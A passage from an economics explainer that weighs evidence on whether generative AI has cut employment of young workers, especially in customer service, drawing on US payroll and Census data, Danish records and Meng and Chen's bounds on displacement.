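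Education matters much more. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may be particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The figures can't show which explanation is right, so the true gap could be anywhere between the two estimates.

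The education objection is weaker for customer service, because most of these jobs don't require a degree. Among occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this difference extended to workers up to age 30. Customer service representatives show the same age pattern.

Exposed jobs did much better than other jobs early in the pandemic, before ChatGPT. Their advantage over the least exposed jobs grew by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, but has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so the boom doesn't easily explain them. However, the Stanford lab notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier falls probably had other causes.

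A general hiring slowdown could also hurt young people most, because more of them are looking for a first job. Higher Ed Dive describes research by the economists Rodgers and Kassens, who call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy. They attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This differs from automation, because employers can turn down a young person for lacking a skill even if no machine has taken over the job. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* lists the other factors they tested, including weaker overall demand for labour and a smaller foreign-born population.

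Offshoring can't explain everything either. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found slower growth in exposed jobs even among occupations that people can't do from home, such as receptionists and bank tellers, which employers can't easily move abroad. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with AI being the cause, but states that adopt AI early probably differ in other ways too.

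The size of the gap may be particular to ADP's clients. For 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2 points, compared with 13 points in ADP's data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young workers' employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Many receptionists work in healthcare, so applying the 19% gap to them would be unwise.

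### Census and Danish records

In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used government records that link employers to their workers and found a similar decline. The records allow comparisons of industries within each state, but not of occupations. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch in the most exposed fifth of industry-and-state groups, but remained stable in less exposed industries.

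Fewer hires were again the main cause. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it was calculated against a smaller number of young workers. For example, an employer that hires 20 people a year for a team of 100 has a hiring rate of 20%. If the team shrinks to 88 and the employer hires 18, the rate is slightly higher even though fewer people get a job.

The fall in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, too soon for almost any company to have reorganised its customer service around a chatbot, so the timing is limited evidence that AI caused it. Some employers may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve. Tucker also found earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. These records don't identify information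 work separately, because a young insurance clerk and a young programmer at the same insurer are counted the same way.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, the main evidence on the other side, found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to monthly official records up to December 2024. They then compared changes in earnings and hours between people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. FlowingData (2025) notes that an earlier version covered 7,000 workplaces and found no significant effect in any of the occupations, including customer support.

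The workplace results are especially relevant to displacement because unfilled vacancies would reduce a workplace's total hours. A study that followed only existing employees would miss them. An earlier abstract, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also reports no effect in early-career jobs. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that the decline among young workers in Denmark isn't concentrated in workplaces that encourage chatbot use. One would expect it to be if AI were causing the decline through the employers that adopted it.

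The only evidence here on what happened to tasks also comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers mostly adapted to AI by reorganising work, and that people who adopted it were moving into better-paid occupations, though too few moved for average earnings to rise. This looks like tasks being reallocated and roles changing without job loss. But the study covers chatbots that employees used themselves, up to the end of 2024, so it can't show what happens when an employer lets an AI agent answer customers.

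### How much displacement the null results allow

A study that finds no clear effect may have shown that the effect is small, or it may have been too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen examine which is true of the main American studies. Surveys covering late 2024 to mid-2026 found that employed adults spent 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, the effect on total employment would have been small and easy to miss.

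To compare this possibility with the employment data, Meng and Chen assume that

change in log employment = −*q* × share of working time spent using AI

Small changes in log employment are nearly the same as percentage changes. Each hour spent using AI saves about 0.36 hours, so *q* would be about 0.36 if employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs, and zero if they turned none of it into fewer jobs.

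Meng and Chen then re-estimated two studies that had found no clear fall in exposed jobs. One is by the Budget Lab at Yale University and the other is by the economist Bharat Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study. Both use the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. The re-estimated results are consistent with any *q* up to 0.39 for the Yale study and up to 0.45 for Chandar's. If employers cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, *q* would be 0.36 in the Yale study and 0.35 in Chandar's, so neither study rules out that possibility.

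If the 160 people at the invented call centre spent a fifth of their time using AI, and the employer turned all the time saved into job cuts, about 149 staff would remain. The Yale comparison would rule out only a fall below 148, so it can't distinguish between an employer that kept everyone and one that cut 11 posts.

The data are also compatible with no job losses, so the argument doesn't show that any such cuts took place. The Yale result narrowly fails to exclude full conversion, and would exclude it if AI use rose slightly more steeply with exposure than Meng and Chen assume. They also assume that every occupation responds in the same way, and they made some of their choices after seeing the results. A different approach, which compares 686 occupations in the employer survey, is much further from excluding full conversion. Its standard error would have to be 51 to 64% smaller.

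The argument may apply to Denmark as well. The Danish study rules out only effects larger than 2%, and if Danish workers saved about as much time as Americans, turning all of that time into shorter hours would have reduced their hours by roughly 2%. The Danish workers were all in highly exposed occupations and may have saved more than that, which would make the study more informative. Meng and Chen leave the results from Denmark, Tucker and the payroll study off their main scale because the outcomes and the groups of workers are too different.

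For customer service, the calculation probably understates how many jobs are at stake. The surveys ask employed people how much they use AI and how much time it saves them. When an AI agent answers a question about a late parcel without an employee, nobody reports using AI or saving time. A call centre could automate 42% of its contacts this way, and the surveys would not record it. Meng and Chen recommend that researchers publish AI hours for each occupation alongside its employment. For call centres, researchers would also need the number of contacts that no employee handled.
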